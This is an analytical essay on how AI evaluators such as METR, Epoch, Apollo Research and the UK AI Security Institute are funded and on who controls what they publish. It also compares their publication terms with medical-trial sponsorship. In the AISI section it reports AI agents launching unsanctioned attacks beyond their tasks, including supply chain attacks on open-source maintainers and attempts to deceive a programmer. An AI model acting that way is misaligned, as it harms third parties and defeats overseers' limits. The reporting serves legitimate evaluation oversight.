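Epoch's totals don't settle the question either. It reported raising $10.3 million in 2025 from donors and collaborators. The 2025 donations it lists with amounts add up to just under $10 million, which leaves about $350,000 for smaller donors, one grant without a stated amount, and all 13 of the year's commissioned projects and consultations. Those 13 would average less than $27,000 each, which is suspiciously low for an organisation that aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Epoch may count multi-year grants differently in its total and its list of donations.

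The share of income matters because an evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one developer may have to dismiss staff if it loses that client, while one that gets 3% can afford the loss. Epoch could publish the share of its income that comes from each developer without disclosing the price of each contract, which clients may want to keep confidential.

### OpenAI's payments to outside testers

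OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models. METR is among those that decline payment. OpenAI promises that "No payment is ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment."

OpenAI's promise to pay testers regardless of their findings is an important minimum, because nobody should believe reports from a tester that earns a bonus for finding a model safe. But the promise covers only the fee for the current job, and OpenAI can still hire someone else for the next one. A tester that charges $200,000 per evaluation and expects four a year could lose $800,000 of annual income after a harsh report, even if OpenAI had paid every invoice in full.

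The contract excerpts that OpenAI published also restrict how testers can use the work they create. In some contracts, the tester keeps the right to use it for research and education. In others, OpenAI licenses that right back to the tester, which implies that OpenAI owns the work. Neither version lets the tester sell the work to anyone else, and a separate excerpt lets the tester use it only for services to OpenAI.

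These terms, read literally, could be a serious problem for a company that sells evaluations. If it spent six months building a hacking test under such a contract, it couldn't then charge Anthropic to run the same test, and the public would lose a chance to compare the two developers' models. The tester could avoid this by building the test before signing, or by negotiating to keep ownership, as some testers may already have done.

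Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Irregular, which tests their hacking skills, have both published work after OpenAI reviewed it. OpenAI cites Apollo's report on o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as examples. OpenAI's offer to pay assessors would cover both organisations, but the company doesn't say which assessors accepted money, how much they received or whether they took free model use instead. Readers therefore can't tell from its policy whether a favourable finding came from a paid assessor.

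Apollo's newer embedded agreement does not allow findings to be redacted merely because they are unfavourable. This limit is particularly valuable to an evaluator paid by a developer, which has more reason than a donor-funded one to give way in an argument over wording.

### Whether evaluators should take the money

The best argument for developer funding is that it gets expensive tests built. Epoch says its main cost for Open Problems is paying mathematicians, because the problems and verifiers take so much labour. Donors pay for some of this work, but Epoch had approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before it made its deal with OpenAI. OpenAI had paid for the test on which o3 scored 10%. Without the deal, the public might have had a smaller benchmark or waited longer for one.

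Payment may also make it easier for an evaluator to get technical help and early access to models. METR gets both without payment, but a contract obliges a paying client to cooperate, and the client's staff may take a project more seriously if it appears in their budget.

However, the client usually decides what the evaluator will study, and a no-veto clause doesn't change that. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch to examine the mathematical abilities of Grok 4 and Gemini Deep Think. Those are legitimate subjects, and Epoch may have reported on them with complete independence. But a company has much more reason to commission a study of something its model does well, such as mathematics, than a study of how often the model deceives its users.

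An evaluator can limit this bias by charging clients enough to fund work it chooses itself. Epoch says it uses any profits from client work for its mission, mainly to subsidise its public research. If a developer's fee for a mathematics test also paid for an unwelcome study of deception, the developer would have less control over what the public learns. That depends on the evaluator being willing to publish such a study about a client, and on the client continuing to hire it afterwards.

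A developer may have good reasons to keep a problem set secret, because publishing the problems would ruin the test. Hiding the funder has no comparable benefit. Naming OpenAI would not have revealed any answers, and it would have let the mathematicians decide whether to work for the company.

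## Donors, free model use and conflict of interest rules

An evaluator that turns down developers' money has to raise funds elsewhere, usually from donors or governments. These funders can still affect what the evaluator publishes, even if they have no right to read or block a draft.

The most obvious way a donor can influence an evaluator's findings is by deciding whether to renew its grant. As with developers' fees, the danger is greatest when one source provides much of the evaluator's income. An evaluator with ten donors who give equal amounts could survive losing any one of them, though donors with similar views may all leave for the same reason. Grants that last several years also help, because staff with three years of funding needn't worry about how a donor will react to this month's report.

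Donors can also influence which topics an evaluator studies. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. One of these was a new programme to assess the risk that developers will lose control of their AI systems. If donors had funded everything except that programme, the public would have learned less about this risk, even if METR had published everything it wrote.

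According to METR's *Why donate?*, gifts made through the donation platform every.org arrive in unrestricted batches, so someone who gives $500 that way can't choose which topic the money funds. A foundation that negotiates its own grant may still be able to.

Personal ties to developers are harder to deal with. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She had also signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, though she later said that, according to legal advice, it was unlikely to be enforceable. An enforceable agreement would have let OpenAI restrict what METR's head said about the company, even without a contract with METR.

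An evaluator can require staff to sell shares and keep people with a financial interest off particular projects, but it can't do much about friendships or shared beliefs. Infobae notes that several of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Such donors might be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming report than after a reassuring one, which would bias findings in the opposite direction from developers' money.

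Evaluators funded by donors who fear AI might be inclined to publish results that make it look more capable. METR's randomised trial of experienced open-source programmers is some evidence against this, because it found that they overestimated how much AI tools helped them. However, a donor who fears AI may still value research showing that it is less useful than people think.

### METR's funding rules

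METR takes no money from AI companies, so a developer that dislikes one of its reports can't punish METR by cancelling a fee, as it could with a paid tester.

METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) or at their direction. It used to be less strict. Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. People who worked for the companies METR evaluates could therefore have supplied almost half of its money, which Barnes herself listed as an example of a conflicting incentive.

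Because the ban includes the words "at the direction of", an employee can't get round it by telling a charitable fund to send the money. But the ban doesn't mention investors, or former employees who have kept their shares. It also may not cover an employee who donates to a pooled fund without giving instructions. METR receives money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. If an OpenAI engineer gave $100,000 to one of these funds and its managers chose to support METR, the engineer would arguably not have directed the gift. That isn't a serious problem, because the engineer would have no grant to withhold from METR after a harsh report.

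Refusing employees' money could have made it harder for METR to hire. Barnes explained that METR competes for researchers with AI companies, which were offering rapidly rising pay. But METR can evidently afford the stricter rule, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae.

METR summarises its full conflict of interest policy as a commitment to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosing conflicts in the report is better than disclosing them on a funding page, which most readers will never visit. However, METR decides which conflicts remain. If a researcher who left Anthropic a year ago has sold her shares, METR might reasonably consider the conflict resolved and leave it out of a report on Anthropic, though some readers would still want to know about it.

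### Free tokens

METR refuses developers' money but accepts free use of their models. It acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express, describes this as an exchange in which the companies provide computing credits and METR helps test their models.

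Free tokens are worth as much to METR's budget as cash when they replace something it would otherwise have bought. The amounts can be large, as the cost of Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems showed. METR's funding page doesn't give the value of its tokens. METR could now replace them with donations if they were worth $2 million a year, but losing them would be a crisis if they were worth $50 million a year.

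METR can't replace all of this support with money, because it can't buy tokens for a model that isn't on sale. Free use for an evaluation before release is part of the access discussed earlier. But Barnes said that several companies also gave METR continuing free use for research, even when it wasn't evaluating their models. That is much more like a donation, and METR could often pay for it instead.

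The drawback of paying for tokens is that METR would spend donors' money on the products of the companies it evaluates, and would have less left for researchers. A cheaper improvement would be to publish the approximate value of the free tokens it receives from each developer, so that readers could see whether METR depended heavily on one of them.

Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that couldn't do its research without free use of Claude would fail the operational part, even if Anthropic had never given it money. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators and has little reason to reject one for relying on free access.

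Developers also want high scores on METR's chart of time horizons. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the top score and that Wall Street investors study the chart closely. If a company cut off METR's tokens after a bad report, its next model might not appear on the chart.

### Money from governments

METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

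Governments have their own reasons to dislike a finding. A minister might not want to hear that a company building data centres in the country is unsafe. The UK institute, one of METR's funders, also tests models and publishes some of its results, so METR could one day have to criticise its work. In Europe, METR is paid to advise on methods, which gives it an interest in defending the ones it recommended.

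METR's conflict of interest rules are mainly about companies. It promises to disclose unresolved conflicts in its assessments of companies, but this may not cover a paper about a government's tests. METR doesn't state on its funding page how much the UK institute gave, or whether the institute or the European AI Office can review what METR publishes. Some of this may be confidential, since METR applies its confidentiality levels to information about funding and policy work. The European contract is probably too small to give the AI Office much power over METR's budget, but readers can't judge whether the same is true of the British grant without knowing its size.

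### How Epoch and Apollo compare

Epoch AI accepts money from developers, so it relies on disclosure and on its choice of projects. Donors still provide most of its funding. The amounts listed on its *Funders* page add up to about $50.1 million since 2022, of which the foundation Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million, or about 96%. The total leaves out small donors, one grant without a stated amount and Epoch's income from clients.

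A foundation in that position can influence an evaluator's work without a veto. Coefficient Giving made large general grants to Epoch in April 2023, April 2024 and April 2025, so Epoch may have had to think about renewal every spring in those years. The foundation's much larger grant of October 2026 would give Epoch more security if it covers several years. Coefficient Giving also paid $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. The tracker is a good project, and there is no sign that the foundation has tried to influence a finding, but it helped to decide that Epoch would work on data centres.

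Epoch considers editorial independence when it chooses partners but doesn't promise to refuse every partner that won't grant it. The exact terms of a contract therefore matter. The FrontierMath contract, for example, kept OpenAI's role secret.

Epoch also has an unusual conflict of interest because it invests in AI and semiconductor stocks. It explains that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but Epoch profits when those companies do well. If Epoch bought shares in a developer and then evaluated that developer, the investment would also conflict with Anthropic's standard on equity.

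Some others in the field are stricter about shares than Epoch. Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, bars its staff from owning individual stocks in companies it writes about, or funds that specialise in AI, but allows broad index funds (*Editorial standards and ethics*). Adopting Transformer's rule would be a simple solution for Epoch.

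Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite approach to METR. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in established industries. Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate, but rejects work if the pay depends on the result. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

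| | METR | Epoch AI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | Refuses it | Accepts commissions and lists clients | Asks for a market rate, whatever the result |
| Other support from developers | Receives free tokens | Promises to disclose sponsorship and data access | Refuses grants and investments outside its contracts |
| Financial interests | Discloses conflicts it can't remove | Invests in AI stocks | Removes staff with an interest from the evaluation |
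| Public promise that donors can't block findings | None on its funding pages | None, but considers editorial independence when choosing partners | None in its published norms |

If Apollo counts free research tokens as a grant, its ban on miscellaneous grants would require it to refuse support that METR accepts. But Apollo can still lose fees from developers, which METR has never taken. METR's approach protects it better from developers as long as donors keep giving, though Apollo could keep working if donations stopped.

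None of the three publishes a no-veto clause with its donors on these pages. The closest example of what they could promise is Transformer's statement that its funders don't choose its stories or review or influence their content, conclusions or framing. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which evidently doesn't mind a grantee saying this publicly. Epoch could ask to make the same statement about its own grants.

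A contract would be stronger. In it, the funder could promise not to review, delay or approve publications, and not to end a grant because of a finding. The last promise would be hard to enforce, since a funder can always say its priorities have changed. Paying the grant several years in advance would be more reliable.

### Publication rights in medical trials

Nobody has counted how often AI evaluators give up publication rights, but researchers have for clinical trials. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covers 647 randomised trials approved between 2000 and 2003, all with some company involvement, such as funding or a free supply of the drug. The researchers obtained the trial protocols, the plans that investigators submit for approval before a trial starts, from six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany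 and Canada. They then searched for the resulting journal articles and compared those they found with the protocols.

Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of these (86%), the company could disapprove a manuscript or at least review it before publication. Another 39 placed no constraints on the investigators, and 24 referred to separate documents.

The articles rarely disclosed the constraints. Kasenda and colleagues matched 240 of the restrictive protocols to published trials. Of the resulting articles, 45 disclosed the company's rights, 177 did not mention an agreement, and 18 suggested that there had been no constraints. Altogether, 25 articles with an accessible protocol suggested that the authors had been free to publish, and the protocol contradicted 18 of them (72%).

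The 86% figure covers both vetoes and mere rights to review, so it isn't the share of agreements that gave companies a veto. The researchers combined the two because the protocols were often worded ambiguously. An earlier Danish study of 88 protocols, by Gøtzsche and colleagues, found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

Kasenda and colleagues also couldn't tell how the agreements affected what investigators published. In their data, about 61% of trials with a restrictive protocol led to a journal article, compared with 72% of those without constraints. We would expect a difference in this direction if companies blocked some results, but there were so few unrestricted trials that its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 26 percentage points. Most of the unrestricted trials were also led by academics rather than companies, so they may have differed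 in other ways.

A company that sponsors a trial of its own drug is more like an AI developer than a donor. The study is therefore more relevant to OpenAI's approval clauses than to a foundation's grant to Epoch. It is also old, and journals have since demanded more disclosure. METR does better than most of these medical authors because it usually tells readers what rights the developer had.

The results show that readers shouldn't assume researchers were free to publish just because an article mentions no restrictions, or rely on a general assurance of independence when they can't see the agreement. A right to publish doesn't always ensure independence either. Of the 37 articles whose authors suggested they had unrestricted rights, 14 had at least one co-author who worked for the company.

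Medicine has two safeguards that AI evaluation lacks. Medical journal editors advise authors to avoid agreements with any sponsor, for-profit or non-profit, that interfere with their access to data or freedom to publish. An editor can reject a paper if the sponsor controlled its publication, whereas METR and Epoch publish most of their reports on their own websites. Ethics committees also keep trial protocols, which let Kasenda and colleagues discover that authors' statements were wrong. An equivalent for AI would be a public register where evaluators record their publication terms before testing begins.

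### Paying into a common fund

Donors may not be able to support enough evaluators, and developers that pay evaluators directly can choose who tests them. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. They say these amounts are similar to what large US companies pay their financial auditors.

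Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while also earning millions in consulting fees from the company. They propose paying assessors from a common fund, so that an assessor that criticised OpenAI wouldn't need OpenAI to hire it again. They would also rotate assessors that work with a single company, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliate.

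Deciding who runs the fund is the difficult part. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then administer the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They point to the existing AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially ran independently.

Whoever runs the fund would have a lot of power, even without seeing draft reports, because the fund would decide which assessors qualify and which methods they may use. If developers dominated its board, they could approve tests of finished models but not inspections of how companies monitor their agents internally. METR found the monitoring gap at Anthropic through such an inspection. Rival developers might want each other tested rigorously, but they would all benefit from lenient rules.

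Developers could also threaten to leave the fund. If one company paid $50 million into a fund of $150 million, the fund's managers would have as much reason to keep it happy as any evaluator with one large client. A fixed formula prevents a company from quietly reducing its contribution, but the company can still withdraw unless the law requires it to pay. An assessor that fell out with the fund might also struggle to find work elsewhere. The fund could reduce these risks by drawing most of its board from outside the industry and collecting contributions several years ahead.

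METR would have to decide whether money from such a fund counts as funding from AI companies. METR could reasonably accept the money if no developer could influence who received it, but it could no longer say without qualification that it takes no money from AI companies.

The fund also wouldn't guarantee publication by itself. Koivula and Tlaie call for sufficient access and for transparency standards, but don't propose a specific right to publish. A developer could pay its full contribution, accept its assigned assessor, and still insist on approving the report. The fund could prevent this by refusing to send assessors to any developer that demanded approval, and by naming those it refused.

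## Government institutes as evaluators and publishers

A government can fund its institute's evaluations with public money, so the institute doesn't need fees from developers or grants from foundations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If OpenAI disliked a report by either institute, it could not respond by withdrawing fees, because it pays none.

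OpenAI could still refuse to share its next model. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations", whereas the European Commission has legal powers to back up its requests. AISI also tests some models with the developer's safety filters switched off, a form of access that ordinary customers don't have. But a government has more bargaining power than a nonprofit. A company that denied the British government access after a bad report would risk a political row and perhaps stricter regulation.

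A government institute, however, answers to ministers, who could delay a finding or play it down. Secrecy rules can also restrict what it publishes, and the tightest restrictions often apply to results from tests that only a government can run. When the UK government set up its institute, it argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a nerve agent, an evaluator may need experts whose knowledge is classified.

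### Publication policies in Britain and America

In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* gave AISI a lot of discretion over what to publish. AISI aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests.

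The restrictions protect developers' proprietary information and the state's national security, but "sensitive" could cover almost anything that developers or the state would prefer to keep unpublished. As with OpenAI's contracts, much depends on whether a test result for an unreleased model counts as the developer's information. The policy is still better than an approval clause if AISI itself decides what to withhold, but a separate agreement with a developer could take that decision away from AISI.

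The findings AISI published in May 2024 covered five anonymised models, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute*. Businesses couldn't tell whether they were using a model that AISI had found to have weak safeguards, and the model's developer faced little public pressure to fix them. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart were publishing joint evaluations of named models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

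The American institute's current terms are less clear. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the agreements would support information-sharing, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. It didn't list informing the public among these aims, and it didn't say whether developers could review drafts or had to consent before CAISI published.

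Many officials may see a result that the public doesn't. Evaluators from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through a taskforce on national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. If CAISI classified a finding, it would stay unpublished even if the developer had no veto, and CAISI might not be able to tell readers that it had left anything out.

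NIST disclosed that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but didn't say how many had led to a public report. If only ten of 40 had, and two of those described a serious problem, the share of all 40 that found one could be anywhere from 5% to 80%. An institute could narrow this range without revealing secrets by stating each year how many results it withheld, how many of those were unfavourable, and whether it withheld them for commercial or national security reasons.

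Political control can also change the terms of access. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A new government could renegotiate them again and weaken or remove even a good publication clause.

### How AISI published bad news about Anthropic and OpenAI

In August and September 2026, AISI reported that AI agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had attempted attacks well outside the tasks it had set them, first on the live internet and then in simulations.

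The August report arose from a failure in AISI's own testing. Its security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, and AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Noqta (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing website where much of the activity took place, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected people and organisations.

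AISI said it was continuing to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI, but didn't say in the report whether either company had seen a draft. The companies may well have known the main facts in advance, but that doesn't mean either could have stopped the report. Noqta says OpenAI published its own disclosure in parallel. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts of AISI's tests itself, so it could later dispute AISI's interpretation in public. In October, AISI published a further analysis of the behaviour of Anthropic's model.

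The report embarrassed AISI as well as the developers. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider letting such capable agents use the internet, had no system for watching the tests as they ran, and had given the agents faulty instructions in some runs. A department worried about its reputation might have preferred a shorter account, but AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because GitHub and at least one outside programmer had seen some of the activity. The report is therefore good evidence that AISI can be candid about an incident others already know about, but weaker evidence that it would be as candid if nobody else knew.

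The September results are a better test in this respect, because AISI ran the tests in a simulation and no outsider could have found the results by chance. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but OpenAI gave the first public account. OpenAI released the model with a system card on 3 September, and by 7 September Forkast was attributing the finding to AISI. AISI published its own post on 28 September.

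For 25 days, readers therefore depended mostly on how OpenAI presented the finding. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI described the independent evaluations in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement. In the announcement, OpenAI said its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI found unsanctioned attacks more common with Astra than with Sol.

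Both results can be correct, because OpenAI and AISI ran different tests. But someone who read only the launch announcement would have thought that Astra was much better at staying within its limits, and wouldn't have known that a government evaluator had found the opposite. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 9 September the company expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, but didn't say what had prompted the change.

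OpenAI evidently had AISI's results in some form weeks before AISI published them. Help Net Security doesn't report whether OpenAI also reviewed AISI's draft. Letting a developer include such findings in its system card helps customers, who can then read them on the day they start using the model. But AISI could publish its own one-page summary the same day, so that readers wouldn't have to rely on the developer's wording while they wait for the full report.

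AISI included some caveats that helped OpenAI. It warned that the model might have realised it was in a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards, some of which were off during the tests, are designed to block such attacks. Their inclusion doesn't suggest that OpenAI softened the report, because a careful evaluator would have mentioned both points anyway.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished AISI for these reports. On 1 December, AISI published another worrying result, that both Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the many limitations AISI disclosed, including a configuration error that made the models' task easier. OpenAI responded publicly that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. So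 OpenAI was still giving AISI early access that autumn, and it could defend itself without controlling what AISI published.

One developer's good behaviour over a few months can't show how others would react. The December result also came out about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so the public again learned of a serious finding too late to debate whether OpenAI should release the model.

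### What ministers want from the results

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister received the December findings before making a statement on Monday, in which he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. AISI published them the next day, three days before an AI safety summit was due at Buckingham Palace.

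There was nothing improper about this, since a prime minister should hear early about a threat to the country's computer networks. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was also able to publish advice for businesses alongside the results. But the findings supported what the Prime Minister wanted to say, so their publication is little evidence of how the government would treat an inconvenient finding. A harder test would be a result showing that a chatbot used by a ministry leaked claimants' personal data.

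Ministers can also influence how people hear about a finding without changing the report. In December 2025, AISI published a report on two years of testing, which found that the safeguards on every system it had tested could still be bypassed. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged this in a sentence that ended "huge strides are being made". The safeguards had improved, but a journalist in a hurry could easily have written a more positive story than the report justified.

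Governments may also prefer to report on some models over others. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. The finding may well be right, but it is convenient for CAISI, an American agency that wants to understand "the state of international AI competition". If an institute published mostly results on foreign models, it could mislead readers about where the risks are.

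An outside review can help when the government itself is at fault. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, though the two were still working out the scope. METR is well qualified, but AISI is one of its donors and would be choosing its own investigator, much as AI companies choose their evaluators. METR could at least disclose in the review whether AISI was able to redact or delay it.

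### Withholding dangerous detail

Some information is dangerous whoever publishes it. In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposed that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and withhold specific details where necessary. Under this proposal, they should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

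The post gives three examples of what to withhold. One is test material that contains dangerous knowledge, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Another is anything learned from attacking a model, if it would help criminals do the same. The last is test questions that could end up in developers' training data.

In each case, evaluators can still tell readers a good deal. The Canadian institute suggests that evaluators explain how they created and checked a dangerous dataset, and perhaps publish harmless made-up examples. Readers could then learn, for example, that specialists wrote 100 virology questions and human experts marked the answers, without seeing the questions. This is a better compromise than AISI's 2024 policy of keeping the details of its methods confidential. AISI has since become more open, releasing much of its testing software to the public.

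The Canadian institute's examples of reasons for redaction don't include commercial harm or embarrassment to the developer, so a developer that wanted to redact its computing budget would need a different justification. The institute also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, though it doesn't specifically mention approval rights.

The Canadian institute would give different audiences different amounts of detail. For example, if an evaluator found a prompt that defeated a model's safeguards, the institute could give the developer the exact prompt so that it could fix the problem, give other governments' institutes a description of the technique, and tell the public how long the evaluator took to find the prompt and how often it worked.

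Someone could hide an embarrassing finding by declaring it suitable only for trusted readers. That risk depends largely on the default when evaluators aren't sure. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed similar tiers for biological tests, but with the opposite default. Under its *Issue Brief*, evaluators would share information more widely only when they were highly confident that doing so wouldn't create a hazard, which includes drawing attention to a dangerous idea.

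The Forum's caution makes sense for laboratory instructions, which nobody can take back once they are public, but less sense for the conclusion that a model gives dangerous help. That conclusion could still point a terrorist to that model, so a short delay while the developer fixes the problem may be justified. But if evaluators had to be highly confident that a conclusion was harmless before publishing it, the most serious findings would be the hardest to publish.

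Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Sharing would let another institute check a result that the public can't see. But it would offer only limited protection against political interference, because an institute that receives a secret finding usually has to keep it secret too.

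### The international network's guidance

These counterparts belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. In July 2026 the network completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside evaluators.

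The guidance covers only automated tests, in which software marks a model's answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, so it wouldn't have applied to much of what AISI reported in August and September. It also doesn't cover publication rights or whether developers may review drafts. The network plans to cover agents next, which would be a good opportunity to add guidance on both.

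Some of the technical advice would still help an evaluator in a dispute. The network recommends keeping full records of each test, including the model's version and settings and whether its safeguards were on. If a developer claims that the evaluator tested the wrong version, the evaluator can use those records to respond.

The network's most useful idea for protecting findings is preregistration, which its glossary describes as agreeing on the experiments, and even approving draft reports of the results, before the evaluator begins work with the model. An institute could write a report with eight sections, leave blanks for the numbers, and lodge the draft with another institute. If it later published only seven sections, the other institute would know that one was missing and could ask why.

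The network doesn't say who should approve the draft. A developer with that power could object to a test it expected to fail, but not to a result nobody had seen yet. Preregistration also can't protect unplanned findings. AISI had set out to compare two hacking tests in July, so no draft written beforehand would have had a section on agents trying to deceive a real programmer.

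## Standards and laws on publication rights

The evaluators described so far negotiated their own publication terms, which vary widely. For example, Anthropic can't veto the findings of METR's embedded team, but SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that without uniform rules, evaluators face "a lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. A shared standard would give a small evaluator something to cite when a developer asks for approval rights, and a law could settle publication rights before negotiations start.

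To protect a finding, a standard or law has to specify whether the evaluator can publish without the developer's approval and what the developer can redact. It also has to specify whether anyone must disclose redactions and cancelled evaluations, and who enforces the rules.

### What evaluators ask for

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio helped write it.

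One of AEF-1's conditions is that "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." An evaluator owned by OpenAI couldn't meet this condition when testing OpenAI's models. But a developer can hold a veto without controlling the evaluator. METR took no money from OpenAI in June 2026, yet it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators therefore need a right to publish as well as a rule against control.

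The AI Evaluator Forum asked for that right in its open letter on embedded evaluators, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to "maintain full editorial control", which is incompatible with an approval clause. They also want evaluators to be transparent about their methods, findings and access, and about "the broader terms of the evaluation". An evaluator couldn't disclose those terms under the excerpted OpenAI contract, which made the agreement itself confidential.

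The letter also asks companies to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's own employees. METR did this when it told readers that Anthropic had expressed less certainty in its private risk report than in the public one. Under the letter's terms, the developer would have to allow such a comparison.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had signed the letter when the Forum published it on 18 September, and Transluce now puts the number above 200. But nobody enforces the letter. Two months after it was published, OpenAI announced its pilot with Transluce. Although Transluce chairs the Forum, it didn't get full editorial control, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

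Transluce may have been right to accept. It disclosed the restriction, and it can tell the public which of its requests for access OpenAI declined. Refusing might have achieved little, because OpenAI could have offered the work to someone else. The letter would have more force if the Forum's members agreed not to work under an approval clause, because a developer that wanted an experienced evaluator would then have fewer alternatives.

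### Conflicts that AEF-1 can miss

A right to publish doesn't help if the evaluator has its own reasons to soften a report. AEF-1 therefore requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 checklist leaves large gaps.

The checklist requires evaluators to state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer was still no. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required, and a less scrupulous evaluator could have left out the job talks.

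AEF-1 could easily close this gap by adopting the disclosure period that the scientific journal *PNAS* uses and adding a question about job offers and negotiations. *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

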